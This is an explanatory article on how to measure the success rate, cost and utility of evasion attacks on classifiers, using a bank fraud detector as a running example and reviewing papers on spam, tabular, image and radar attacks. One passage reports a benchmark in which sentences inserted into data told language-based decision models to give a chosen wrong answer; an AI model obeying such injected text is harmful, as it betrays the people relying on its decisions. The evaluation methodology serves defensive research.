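# How to measure the success, cost and utility of evasion attacks on classifiers

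## What an evasion attack is and what is measured

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier assigns it the wrong class. For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words to get it past a filter, or a fraudster might register a new email address because the old one makes a card payment look suspicious. Neither attacker changes the classifier itself. The taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST (2025) therefore places evasion at the deployment stage, after training, and separates it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

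A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose a bank uses one to detect fraudulent card payments. The detector receives each payment as a row of features, such as the amount, the type of card, the device and the domain of the customer's email address. It computes a score between 0 and 1 from these features and flags the payment as fraud if the score is above a decision threshold, say 1/2. Otherwise it lets the payment pass. A payment's label is its true class, fraudulent or honest, which the bank usually learns later, for instance when a customer complains. To evaluate the detector, the bank sets aside a test set of labelled payments that are not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the detector classifies correctly.

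The fraudster starts from a payment x that the detector would flag and looks for an adversarial example, which is an altered version x' that passes. Some changes are impossible, since an amount cannot be negative and the fraudster cannot rewrite the bank's own record of last year's payments. The feasible set of x contains the altered inputs that the attacker could produce from it. The attacker also has a budget, written ε, which is the most they may spend on changing one input.

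An attack's results also depend on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Few fraudsters have white-box access to a bank's detector, but white-box attacks are still worth studying because they show how the detector would perform in the worst case.

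*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) defines three measures of an evasion attack: success rate, average cost and average utility. All three are computed only on eligible inputs, which are the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes do not count as successful attacks. The success rate is the share of eligible inputs for which the attacker overturns the correct label. The average cost is what the attacker spends per successful attack, and the average utility is what remains of the proceeds per successful attack after subtracting that cost. Judging whether an attack is a threat requires all three measures, because a method that nearly always works is still useless to a fraudster if each ten-dollar purchase requires a new stolen card.

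### Costs and payoffs in spam filtering

Researchers first assigned a cost to each change in work on spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a feature of a message has a cost, the costs add up, and the spammer receives a payoff if the message gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message classified as legitimate, and makes them only if they cost less than the payoff. The filter also has payoffs, with a large penalty for blocking a legitimate email and a small one for letting spam through.

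One experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The payoff was 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add about 20 words per message. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from single words as though they occurred independently. It missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. A spammer who could only swap words for synonyms still got 408 messages through. Since 94 would have got through anyway, adding words turned 387 correct classifications into errors, and swapping synonyms did so for 314.

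Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounted for the spammer's best move, and it reduced the number of missed messages under the word-adding attack back to 93. This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs and that the spammer also knows the filter's model, which they concede is unlikely in practice. The payoff was also the same for every spam message, so no message was worth more effort than another. The spammer's average utility appears in the mathematics, but the published results give only the filter's utility and errors.

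A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to see which arrive. The attacker aims to find the lowest-cost message that the filter accepts. The cost of that message is the minimal evasion cost, the lowest cost at which a given input can get past the classifier. Lowd and Meek counted lost reward as part of this cost. In credit card fraud, for example, giving up certain purchases may make detection less likely, but it also reduces the fraudster's reward.

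They tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with a cost of 1 for each word added or obscured. When the attacker could draw on a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 changes against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, another model that weighs words separately. Half of the disguises needed at most 14 percent more changes than the true minimum against naive Bayes and 17 percent more against maximum entropy, and none needed more than 50 percent more. The search took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using a list of 1,000 common words instead reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, but each message needed a few more changes.

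The costs look low partly because Lowd and Meek's medians exclude the runs in which the search could not begin. In 16.3 percent of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent of those against maximum entropy, the attacker found no word whose presence or absence changed the classification. An average over successful runs can make an attack's cost look low even when many attempts fail, which is a good reason to report the success rate beside it.

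Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, mainly classified attacks on learning systems. They distinguished causative attacks, which influence a system's training, from exploratory attacks, which probe a system without altering its training. Evasion is an exploratory attack. The paper gives a lower bound on the attacker's effort, but only for a causative attack. The bound counts the data points an attacker must plant before a simple anomaly detector accepts a chosen intrusion, and does not cover the effort of disguising an input. They listed as an open problem whether the effects of attacks can be measured in order to compare the security of learning algorithms. Kireev and colleagues credit the first cost-based formulations of evasion to this paper and to Lowd and Meek, although Dalvi and colleagues had assigned costs to a spammer's changes before either.

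### From cost to distance and back

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others reported that neural networks for image recognition could misclassify a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. Attention moved to images, and researchers largely gave up costs in favour of geometric distances between the original input and the altered one. The most common are the L_p distances. If the attacker changes the m features of an input by the amounts δ₁, …, δₘ, the L_p distance is

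‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

With p = 1, the L_p distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest single change, which is the L_∞ distance. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 3 units and another by 4, the L₁ distance is 7, the L₂ distance is 5 and the L_∞ distance is 4.

A standard attack on an image classifier searches all altered pictures within a distance ε of the original for the one that maximises the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The radius ε does not measure monetary cost. Limiting the distance makes sense for pictures because every feature is the colour of a pixel, all features share one scale, and a small distance is a reasonable indication that nobody will notice the change and that the picture still shows the same object.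 NIST still describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample, for instance by some measure of distance.

Mathematically, the break with the earlier work was smaller than it looks. The cost function that Lowd and Meek analysed was already an L₁ distance with a separate weight for each feature. But those weights represented the cost to the attacker of changing each feature, whereas the radius in image research represents how much an image can change before a viewer notices.

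Kireev and colleagues argue that this second meaning breaks down for tabular data, where each column measures something different. Their example is a fraudulent payment of $200 sent from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether raising the amount to $201 is "imperceptible", and the question makes even less sense for a switch from Android to iPhone. Encoding the device as a string of zeros and ones would make it possible to compute a distance, but changing the device would then count as much as changing the card, although new card details cost a fraudster far more than software that disguises a phone. Perceptibility may also be irrelevant, since a fraudster who gets past the detector by raising the amount from $200 to $2,000 profits from the change even though it is very visible.

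They therefore went back to a cost function c(x, x'), which gives the cost of turning x into x' and is zero only if nothing changes. It can handle categories as well as numbers. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can make an increase more expensive than a decrease, and it can add up the cost of several changes in dollars. They also dropped the usual requirement that the altered input keep its true class, arguing that an attacker who reaches the goal with a feasible and affordable change is a threat whether or not the true class changes.

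A bank does not know a fraudster's expenses and has to estimate them. Kireev and colleagues argue that limiting changes by distance has the same problem, because someone still has to decide how large a change to allow. They add that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. These arguments are reasonable, but if the bound were far too low, the bank would defend against attackers who do not exist, possibly making its classifier less accurate. They name their dependence on estimated costs, budgets and gains as the main limitation of their work.

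Measuring only cost makes a $20 payment and a $2,000 payment look equally valuable to the attacker. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the gain, which is what the attacker receives if the altered input gets through, vary by input, whereas Dalvi and colleagues used one payoff for all spam. An attacker can then be cost-bounded, with the same budget for every input, or utility-bounded, willing to spend more on a larger payment as long as enough profit remains.

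### Datasets, models and attacker

Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on three public datasets. The table gives the average clean accuracy of their models before any defence.

| Dataset | Size | What the classifier predicts | What the attacker can change | Attacker's gain | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | about 3,400 accounts | whether an account is a bot | activity figures such as likes and retweets | number of followers | 77.5% |
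| IEEE-CIS | about 600,000 transactions | whether a transaction is fraudulent | card type, email domain, device type | transaction amount | 75.5% |
| HomeCredit | about 300,000 loan applicants | whether an applicant will repay | 28 of the 33 features used, from the hour of the application to stated income | amount of the loan | 68.0% |

The researchers used real data but hypothetical attackers. They set the price of each change themselves, based partly on darknet market prices for accounts, cards and SIM cards.

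The researchers attacked three types of model in common use, ranging from simple to elaborate. Logistic regression forms a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a score. Gradient-boosted decision trees combine many small trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. TabNet is a neural network designed for tables. The researchers left logistic regression on HomeCredit out of their results because it did no better than chance.

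Their attacker has black-box access and may submit any input and read the classifier's score. Lowd and Meek's spammer had less information, seeing only whether a message arrived. A score shows whether a change has brought the input closer to the threshold, even when the verdict stays the same, but a shop's payment terminal does not normally display one. The feasible set is also large, because any numeric feature the attacker can change may take any positive value, any such categorical feature may take any of its possible values, and the researchers treated these features as independent of one another. In the main experiments the attacker cannot alter the gain, which for a fraudster is the amount of the payment.

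The attacker also does all the testing before deploying anything. A fraudster in this model tries altered payments on the detector, learns which would pass, and only then pays for the new email address or card. An attempt that fails in testing costs nothing, so the average cost covers only changes the attacker already knows will work.

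## Computing the attack success rate

The attack success rate is a share of inputs, but researchers disagree about which inputs to count. For the same attack on the same payments, the formulas in use can give 48, 60 or 68 percent, depending on how they treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack.

Under the definition of Kireev and colleagues, an evaluator works through five steps:

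1. Run the classifier on the unaltered test inputs and record its answers.
2. Keep the inputs whose answer matches the true label. These are the eligible inputs.
3. Run the attack on every eligible input.
4. Check that each altered input is feasible and that the change costs no more than the budget.
5. Count the altered inputs that pass this check and that the classifier now gets wrong, and divide by the number of eligible inputs.

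Suppose the bank's test set contains 1,000 fraudulent payments, of which the detector flags 800 and misses 200. The evaluator sets the 200 aside and attacks the 800. For 480 of them, the attack finds a feasible, affordable change that gets the payment through, so the success rate is 480/800, or 60 percent. The other 320 payments stay in the denominator, whether the attacker ran out of money, ran out of time or never found a promising change, because dropping them would give every attack a success rate of 100 percent.

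Any search procedure can serve as the attack in the third step. Kireev and colleagues call theirs Universal Greedy. It starts from the original input, tries every single-feature change, and keeps the one that moves the classifier's score furthest per unit of cost. It repeats this from the new input until the classifier gives the wrong answer or no remaining change fits the budget. The search only visits feasible inputs within the budget, so it already does the fourth step's check. Other attacks ignore these limits while they search, so the evaluator has to check their output afterwards.

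A success rate applies only to the budget at which the evaluator measured it. On the IEEE-CIS dataset of card transactions, Universal Greedy's success rate, averaged over the three types of model, was 45.3 percent with a budget of $10 and 56.6 percent with $30. Kireev and colleagues priced a new card at $20, so an attacker could buy one only with the larger budget.

In symbols, let F(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to x, y the true label of x, and A(x) the altered input that the attack produces. If the attack finds nothing, A(x) is simply x. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

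ASR = Pr[F(A(x)) ≠ y | F(x) = y].

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula gives the probability that the classifier is wrong after the attack, given that it was right before.

### Other rates from the same counts

The bank's counts also yield three other figures that appear in research papers, sometimes under the same name.

| Figure | Payments counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
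| Attack success rate (conditional) | 480 flagged before the attack and passed after it | 800 flagged before the attack | 60% |
| Joint rate | 480 flagged before the attack and passed after it | all 1,000 | 48% |
| Unconditioned rate | 680 passed after the attack, including the 200 missed from the start | all 1,000 | 68% |
| Robust accuracy | 320 flagged before and after the attack | all 1,000 | 32% |

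Kireev and colleagues describe the conditional rate in words, as a proportion of the correctly classified examples. The formula they print next to this description is the joint probability,

Pr[F(A(x)) ≠ y and F(x) = y],

which is the share of all test inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it. This share can never exceed the classifier's accuracy. Even a perfect attack on the bank's detector would reach only 80 percent.

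Their results fit the description better than the formula. On the IEEE-CIS data, they report that attacks on TabNet can succeed for close to 100 percent of examples, although its accuracy is about 77 percent. On TwitterBot, a dataset of social media accounts, their cost-bounded attacks succeed 80 to 85 percent of the time on average, although the undefended models have an average accuracy of 77.5 percent. A joint rate cannot exceed the accuracy if both are measured on the same inputs. Judging from these numbers, Kireev and colleagues probably computed the conditional rate and made a mistake in the printed formula. This argument is weaker if they attacked inputs from only one class, because the classifier's accuracy on that class could be higher than its overall accuracy.

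Two papers avoid this confusion by writing the conditional rate as a ratio of two counts. Both divide the number of inputs the model got right before the attack and wrong after it by the number it got right before the attack. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates metal reflectors placed on and around a military vehicle to make a model misidentify it in radar images. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the soundtrack of videos to make models answer questions about them wrongly.

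A reader who knows the share of inputs that the classifier got right at the start can convert one rate into another. Call this share a and the unconditioned rate U. The inputs that end up wrong are those that were wrong from the start, a share of 1 − a, plus those that the attack overturned, a share of a × ASR. So

U = (1 − a) + a × ASR, and therefore ASR = (U − (1 − a)) / a.

For the bank, a is 0.8 and U is 0.68, which gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.6. The joint rate is easier to convert, since dividing it by a gives the success rate: 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. For robust accuracy, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the relation

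robust accuracy = a × (1 − ASR),

or 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the bank. None of these conversions is possible if a paper leaves out a.

The conversion for U assumes that inputs misclassified before the attack stay misclassified after it. It also requires a to be measured on the same inputs as the success rate. The bank is scoring only fraudulent payments, so a is the share of those payments that the detector flags, not its accuracy over all payments. If the evaluator mistakenly used an overall accuracy of, say, 95 percent, the formula would give (0.68 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 66 percent instead of 60.

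### How much the denominator matters

The gap between the unconditioned rate and the success rate is (1 − a) × (1 − ASR), so it is largest when the classifier is inaccurate and the attack is weak. The main model of Lemeire and colleagues had a test accuracy of 99.6 percent, and their attack with four reflectors succeeded 69.1 percent of the time on average. The joint rate would be about 68.8 percent and the unconditioned rate about 69.2 percent, so the choice of denominator would hardly matter. It matters much more on tabular data. For example, the HomeCredit models had an average accuracy of 68 percent, so an attack that overturns half of their correct answers has a joint rate of 34 percent and an unconditioned rate of 66 percent.

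*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents an attack on neural networks trained on tabular data, uses the unconditioned rate. It divides the number of test inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack by the total number of test inputs. One of the models predicts whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, using the Adult dataset, and is right for 86.1 percent of the unaltered inputs. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score 13.9 percent. Against the same type of network trained to recognise phishing websites, where accuracy is 94.7 percent, it would score only 5.3 percent, so a weak attack could look almost nine points better on the income data.

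If this formula gave a rate of 50 percent on the income model, the conditional rate would be (0.5 − 0.139)/0.861, or about 42 percent. The ranking of attacks on the same model would not change, because the unconditioned rate always rises with the conditional one, but the differences between attacks would shrink. On the bank's detector, two attacks with conditional rates of 40 and 60 percent have unconditioned rates of 52 and 68 percent, which reduces the difference from 20 points to 16.

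Ben-Tov and colleagues call their measure widely accepted. A bank could use it to measure how much fraud gets through in total when fraudsters adapt, but it does not isolate the attack's contribution. For this reason, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack. They trained image classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions to find out whether pictures with more pixels are easier to attack. Models trained at different resolutions may also differ in accuracy, and a success rate computed over all inputs would mix that difference into the result. The researchers also fixed the success rate at 90 percent and compared how much distortion the attack needed to reach it on each model, finding that less was enough at higher resolutions.

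Sometimes an evaluator has no record of which inputs were correct at the start. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, faced this problem when they compared 36 image classifiers under changes such as coloured masks, noise and shifts in artistic style. For some attacks they had only the altered pictures, without the clean originals. They took the model's accuracy on a similar set of clean pictures, subtracted its accuracy on the altered ones, and divided the difference by the clean accuracy:

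approximate ASR = (clean accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / clean accuracy.

They tested the shortcut on 19 attacks for which they had both versions of every picture. Over the 684 pairs of model and attack, the shortcut underestimated the true success rate by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points.

The shortcut underestimates the success rate when some inputs that the model initially got wrong become right after the change, because these corrections raise the accuracy after the attack. If r is the share of initially wrong inputs that become right, the underestimate is r × (1 − a)/a. Suppose the bank's evaluator had also altered the 200 missed payments, and the detector then flagged 20 of them. After the attack, the detector would flag 340 payments instead of 320. The shortcut would give (0.80 − 0.34)/0.80 = 57.5 percent, although the attack still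 overturned 60 percent of the correct answers.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that the shortcut still ranks models consistently, which was enough for their comparison. But their test used attacks for which the clean originals existed. When a substitute set replaces missing originals, its pictures may be easier or harder to classify than the originals, which could push the estimate in either direction. An evaluator who runs the attack can avoid this problem by storing the classifier's answer for each input before and after the attack, and can then compute every rate in this section from those answers.

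### Which errors count

A fraudster gains only if the detector classifies a fraudulent payment as honest. Kireev and colleagues call the attacker's starting class the source class and the class the attacker wants the target class. For the fraudster, these are fraud and honest. Making the detector flag honest payments might suit someone who wants to annoy the bank's customers, but counting such errors would make the success rate a less accurate measure of the fraudster's success. An evaluation should therefore state whether the attack started from one class or from all of them.

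When several source classes matter, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine their success rates. Lemeire and colleagues compute the rate for each type of vehicle and then average the results, weighting every type equally. Suppose an attack fools a model on 810 of 900 tank pictures and 10 of 100 truck pictures. The average is 50 percent, whereas pooling all the pictures gives 82 percent. The average better shows whether the attack works on every type of vehicle, while the pooled rate weights each type by its number of pictures in the test set.

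With more than two classes, an attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success, or targeted, meaning that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. The bank's detector has only two classes, so the two are the same. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for decision models, which read an instruction and some data and return a choice, a judgement or a score, for example to select a tool or filter content. In one group of attacks, the attacker inserted a sentence telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. For Jev, one of the models, the untargeted success rate was 54.4 percent and the targeted rate was 49.6 percent, counting a success if any of the attack texts worked in either of two places. The targeted rate can never be higher than the untargeted rate for the same attack, because every targeted success is also an error.

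When an attack produces several altered versions of each input, the success rate can be computed per input or per version. Lan and colleagues report both. Their sample-level rate is the share of eligible inputs for which at least one version succeeds, and their candidate-level rate is the share of all versions that succeed. Suppose the bank's attack produced five versions of each of the 800 flagged payments, and 1,000 of the 4,000 versions passed. If those 1,000 came from 480 different payments, the sample-level rate would be 60 percent and the candidate-level rate 25 percent.

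The sample-level rate is appropriate when a fraudster can test disguises in advance, as in the setting of Kireev and colleagues, because one working disguise is enough. The candidate-level rate is more appropriate if every attempt is a real payment and a failed one costs money or alerts the bank. The sample-level rate never falls when the attacker tries more versions, so a report needs to state the number of versions with it. For example, Lan and colleagues placed four attack texts in the data that Jev read. Each text alone made the answer wrong for 15 to 32 percent of eligible inputs, but at least one of the four worked for 46.3 percent.

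The rate also depends on how researchers choose the altered inputs. For the final edition of their benchmark, Lan and colleagues favoured inputs that had already fooled several models, then tested 30 models on them. This is a sensible way to make a test difficult and to check whether attacks carry over to new models. However, the selection removed many of the failures, so the resulting rates do not show how often a newly made attack would succeed.

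### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The formula for the success rate compares the classifier's new answer with the true label of the original input. This is one of three comparisons that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found in the literature. If x' is the altered input and y' is its own true label, the definitions are:

- Prediction change: F(x') ≠ F(x). The classifier gives a different answer from before.
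- Error region: F(x') ≠ y'. The classifier is wrong about the altered input.
- Corrupted instance: F(x') ≠ y. The classifier's answer does not match the true label of the original input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. The first condition holds for every eligible input, since the evaluator has removed inputs the classifier initially got wrong. Prediction change and corrupted instance therefore always give the same result on eligible inputs, and the error-region definition can differ only when the alteration changes the true label.

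A fraudulent payment remains fraudulent when the fraudster registers a new email address, so the bank can use any of the three definitions of a successful attack (prediction change, corrupted instance or error region). For loans, the choice of definition matters. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts that an applicant will default. The applicant then takes a second job, which raises their income enough to repay the loan, and the classifier approves the new application. This is a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because approval is now the correct decision. If the applicant had only invented the second job, the approval would be a successful attack under all three.

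Kireev and colleagues use a corrupted-instance definition, since they compare the classifier's new answer with the original label. This fits their decision to ignore whether the true class changes, which makes sense for fraud. In lending, however, it can count an honest improvement as an attack, even though the bank loses nothing when it approves someone who will repay. Datasets also rarely record what the true label of an altered input would be, so most evaluators could not apply the error-region definition.

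Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the input it actually receives. They showed that the choice of definition can change the results considerably for a family of simple rules that output yes only if every feature on a list is present. The difference is greatest for a perfect classifier. It has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under that definition, but under prediction change an attack succeeds whenever the attacker can alter an input enough to change its correct answer.

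Their measure of risk also counts inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it is an unconditioned rate. In one result, the inputs are strings of n zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on about 1 percent of them. An attacker who may change about 1.17 × √n digits in each string can raise the error to 50 percent, whatever the classifier. For strings of 10,000 digits, that is about 117 digits. By the conversion formula, the attack overturns (0.50 − 0.01)/0.99, or 49.5 percent, of the initially correct answers.

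Lan and colleagues show how much checking the true label can lower the success rate. They altered the texts of 1,332 decision tasks in ways meant to preserve the correct answer, such as swapping words or rephrasing sentences. They then gave the altered tasks, without the reference answer, to two other language models and counted a success only if both still found that answer. For Jev, the success rate over all tasks fell from 69.7 to 36.6 percent. The denominator stayed the same, so the whole drop came from successes that failed the check. In a task that asks for the relevant passage, the rate fell from 98.0 to 20.4 percent.

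Many of the rejected texts had presumably become ambiguous or now had a different correct answer. But an altered text might also have led the two checking models to make the same mistake as Jev, in which case the check removed a real success. The lower figure is therefore a cautious estimate. The unchecked figure is hard to defend as a success rate because it includes answers that may have been correct for the altered text.

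### Feasibility as part of success

An altered input that nobody could produce is no threat, even if it fools the classifier. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing website described by features of its code. An attack might set the share of empty links on the page to 100 percent and the share of links to other websites to 20 percent. No real page can have both values, though each is possible alone. They therefore also report a feasible success rate, which counts only altered inputs that fool the model and satisfy a set of constraints. If 40 of the bank's 480 successful disguises violated the constraints, its feasible success rate would be 440/800, or 55 percent.

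The rate depends on the quality of the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract theirs automatically from the training data by looking for combinations of values that almost never occur together. They measure the constraints' quality by completeness, the share of real inputs that satisfy them, and soundness, the share of deliberately spoiled inputs that violate them. Constraints with low soundness let impossible inputs through and make the attack look too successful. Constraints with low completeness reject inputs that could exist and make the attack look weaker than it is. Both figures are necessary because accepting every input gives perfect completeness and rejecting every input gives perfect soundness.

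A low feasible success rate may also reflect a poor attack. Earlier researchers used constraints learned with a different method, obtained feasible success rates of at most 60 percent, and concluded that constraints make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6 percent with the same kind of constraints by using an attack designed for tabular data. Their formula again divides by all test inputs, so this figure may include some inputs that were misclassified before the attack. The result still undermines the earlier conclusion, because it shows that much of the apparent protection came from using a weak attack.

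Kireev and colleagues treat the attacker's features as independent, so every success is feasible by definition and they need no separate feasible rate. If that assumption is wrong, for instance because some card types never occur with certain devices, the success rate may include payments that no fraudster could make.

### Initial errors in software libraries

Most evaluators run attacks with existing libraries, which differ in how they handle inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. TextAttack, a library for attacks on text classifiers, skips these inputs and records them separately from successful and failed attacks. Dividing the number of successes by the total number of successes and failures gives the conditional rate, which is 60 percent for the bank's counts.

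AutoAttack, a set of four attacks on image classifiers, also attacks only the clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. It then reports robust accuracy over all inputs, which would be 32 percent for the bank. A reader has to divide robust accuracy by the initial accuracy and subtract the result from 1 to get the success rate.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a general library, has a function that computes the success rate. For untargeted attacks, it compares the classifier's answers before and after the attack, without using the true label, and divides the number of changed answers by the number of inputs. If the evaluator passed it all 1,000 payments and the detector still missed the same 200 after the attack, the function would return the joint rate of 48 percent. If the detector flagged 20 of those 200 after the attack, the function would count these corrections as successes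 too and return 50 percent. Passing only the eligible payments keeps the missed ones out of the denominator and prevents corrections from being counted as successes.

OpenAttack, another library for text, divides the number of successfully attacked instances by the total number attacked. Here too, the evaluator should first remove the instances that the classifier misclassifies without any attack.

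According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, the library does not run the attack on an input that the model already gets wrong. It returns the unaltered input as an adversarial example at distance 0, whereas a failed attack returns nothing and has an infinite distance. Counting every returned input as a success would overstate the attack's success, giving the bank 680 successes out of 1,000, or 68 percent. The 200 zeros would also lower the average distance, making the attack appear to need smaller changes than it did.

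## Why the success rate is reported apart from accuracy

An attacker has no need to alter a fraudulent payment that the detector already misses. If an evaluator counts that payment as a successful attack, the success rate mixes how often the detector is wrong about unaltered payments with how easily an attacker can overturn its correct answers. Kireev and colleagues score only initially correct inputs to separate their security measures from the classifier's accuracy. Hussain and colleagues do the same to keep a model's ordinary errors from inflating the success rate.

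Suppose the bank retrains its detector, which now flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments instead of 800, and the attack still overturns 60 percent of the correct answers. The attack is as effective as before, but the share of all fraudulent payments that get past the detector during the attack falls from 68 percent (200 missed without disguise and 480 disguised) to 64 percent (100 and 540). Someone who saw only this share might conclude that the new detector is harder to evade, when it has only become better at recognising undisguised fraud.

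### How accuracy and success rate combine

Robust accuracy depends on both properties, and counting the inputs shows how. If there are N test inputs and the classifier gets a share a of them right, a × N inputs are eligible. The attack overturns a share ASR of these, which leaves a × N × (1 − ASR) inputs that are right before and after. Dividing by N gives

robust accuracy = a × (1 − ASR).

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state that this identity holds only if the evaluator attacks just the eligible inputs. If the evaluator attacks every input, any initially wrong answers that become right inflate robust accuracy. The same effect biased the shortcut of Zimmerli and colleagues.

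The documentation of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking that tracks image classifiers' progress in resisting attacks, includes a sample run in which the classifier is right about 46 of 50 pictures, a clean accuracy of 92 percent. One attack changes the answer for 19 of the 46, and a second attack, tried on the remaining 27, changes one more. Together they overturn 20 of 46 correct answers, a success rate of 43.5 percent. The robust accuracy is 26/50, or 52 percent, which equals 0.92 × (1 − 0.435). Neither attack is tried on the four pictures that the classifier got wrong at the start.

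Very different models can have the same robust accuracy. The table shows two hypothetical ones, with counts per 1,000 test inputs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 62% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 8% |
| Wrong before the attack | 50 | 380 |
| Overturned by the attack | 380 | 50 |
| Right before and after | 570 | 570 |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 57% |

Model A classifies almost everything correctly, but attackers can overturn many of its answers. Its owner should find the features that attackers can change most easily and make the model depend on them less. Few attacks on Model B succeed, but it is a poor classifier even without them. It needs better features, more training data or a different type of model, because training it against attacks would address only 50 of its 430 errors.

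The models are equally good only if attackers alter every input. If they alter a share q of the inputs, chosen at random, the share of right answers in use is

a × (1 − q × ASR).

Few classifiers face an attacker on every input. Most of a bank's payments, for example, come from honest customers. When q is 10 percent, Model A is right 91.2 percent of the time and Model B 61.5 percent.

### Why the success rate cannot stand alone

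Kireev and colleagues found a similar contrast on the IEEE-CIS card transactions. The attack's success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against the neural network TabNet. A bank that looked only at this figure would choose logistic regression, even though it classified only 62 percent of transactions correctly. Random guessing would get 50 percent, and the undefended models averaged 75.5 percent.

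Robust accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. TabNet's success rate was close to 100 percent, so its robust accuracy was close to zero. The success rate against logistic regression was then at most about 50 percent, so its robust accuracy was roughly 31 percent or more, assuming that the accuracy and the success rate describe the same inputs. Logistic regression does better on both measures, even though it misclassifies about 38 of every 100 transactions without any attack.

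The model's resistance did not justify even that loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues also trained models with every feature that the fraudster can change blanked out. These models are immune to the attacks they consider, and still had an average accuracy of 68.5 percent on the card data. Removing a feature can improve resistance while lowering accuracy. A model that does not use the type of card gives the fraudster no reason to buy a new one, but it also loses whatever the card type reveals about fraud.

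The success rate can even fall because the detector gets worse. The attack on the bank's detector succeeds for 480 of the 800 flagged payments. If the detector stopped flagging those 480, only the 320 payments on which the attack fails would remain eligible, and the success rate would drop from 60 percent to zero. Fraudsters would be no worse off, because robust accuracy on the fraudulent payments would stay at 32 percent. Clean accuracy on them would fall from 80 to 32 percent.

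Defences sometimes lower an attack's success rate and the model's accuracy together. *SAGE* (2026) reports measurements from data poisoning, where a defence tries to remove the attacker's examples from the training data. In one test, an existing defence called Deep k-NN reduced the attack's success rate from 30 to 20 percent of trials, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 61.5 to 55.8 percent. The paper's own defence reduced the success rate to 10 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 61.7 percent. A defence that discards many harmless examples can suppress an attack while damaging the model, so *SAGE* also reports how much of the training set each defence removed and how much of that was harmless.

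### False positives and the decision threshold

The simplest way to catch every altered payment is to flag all payments. The attack's success rate is then zero, and the detector's clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the 1,000 fraudulent payments are both 100 percent. But the detector is useless because it also flags every honest customer's payments, which none of these figures include.

The missing figure is the false-positive rate, the share of honest payments that the detector flags. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when one class is much larger than the other. If the test set contains 9,000 honest payments besides the 1,000 fraudulent ones, a detector that flags nothing is right about 90 percent of payments. If the attack starts only from fraudulent payments, the detector's robust accuracy over the whole test set is also 90 percent, because the attack leaves the honest payments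 unchanged. The attack's success rate is undefined, because no fraudulent payment is eligible and the formula would divide zero by zero. Reporting the shares of fraudulent and honest payments that the detector flags exposes both useless detectors.

Both shares depend on the decision threshold. If the bank lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, the detector catches more fraud and inconveniences more honest customers, and a fraudster has to lower the score further to get through. For example, a disguise that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4 works at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.3.

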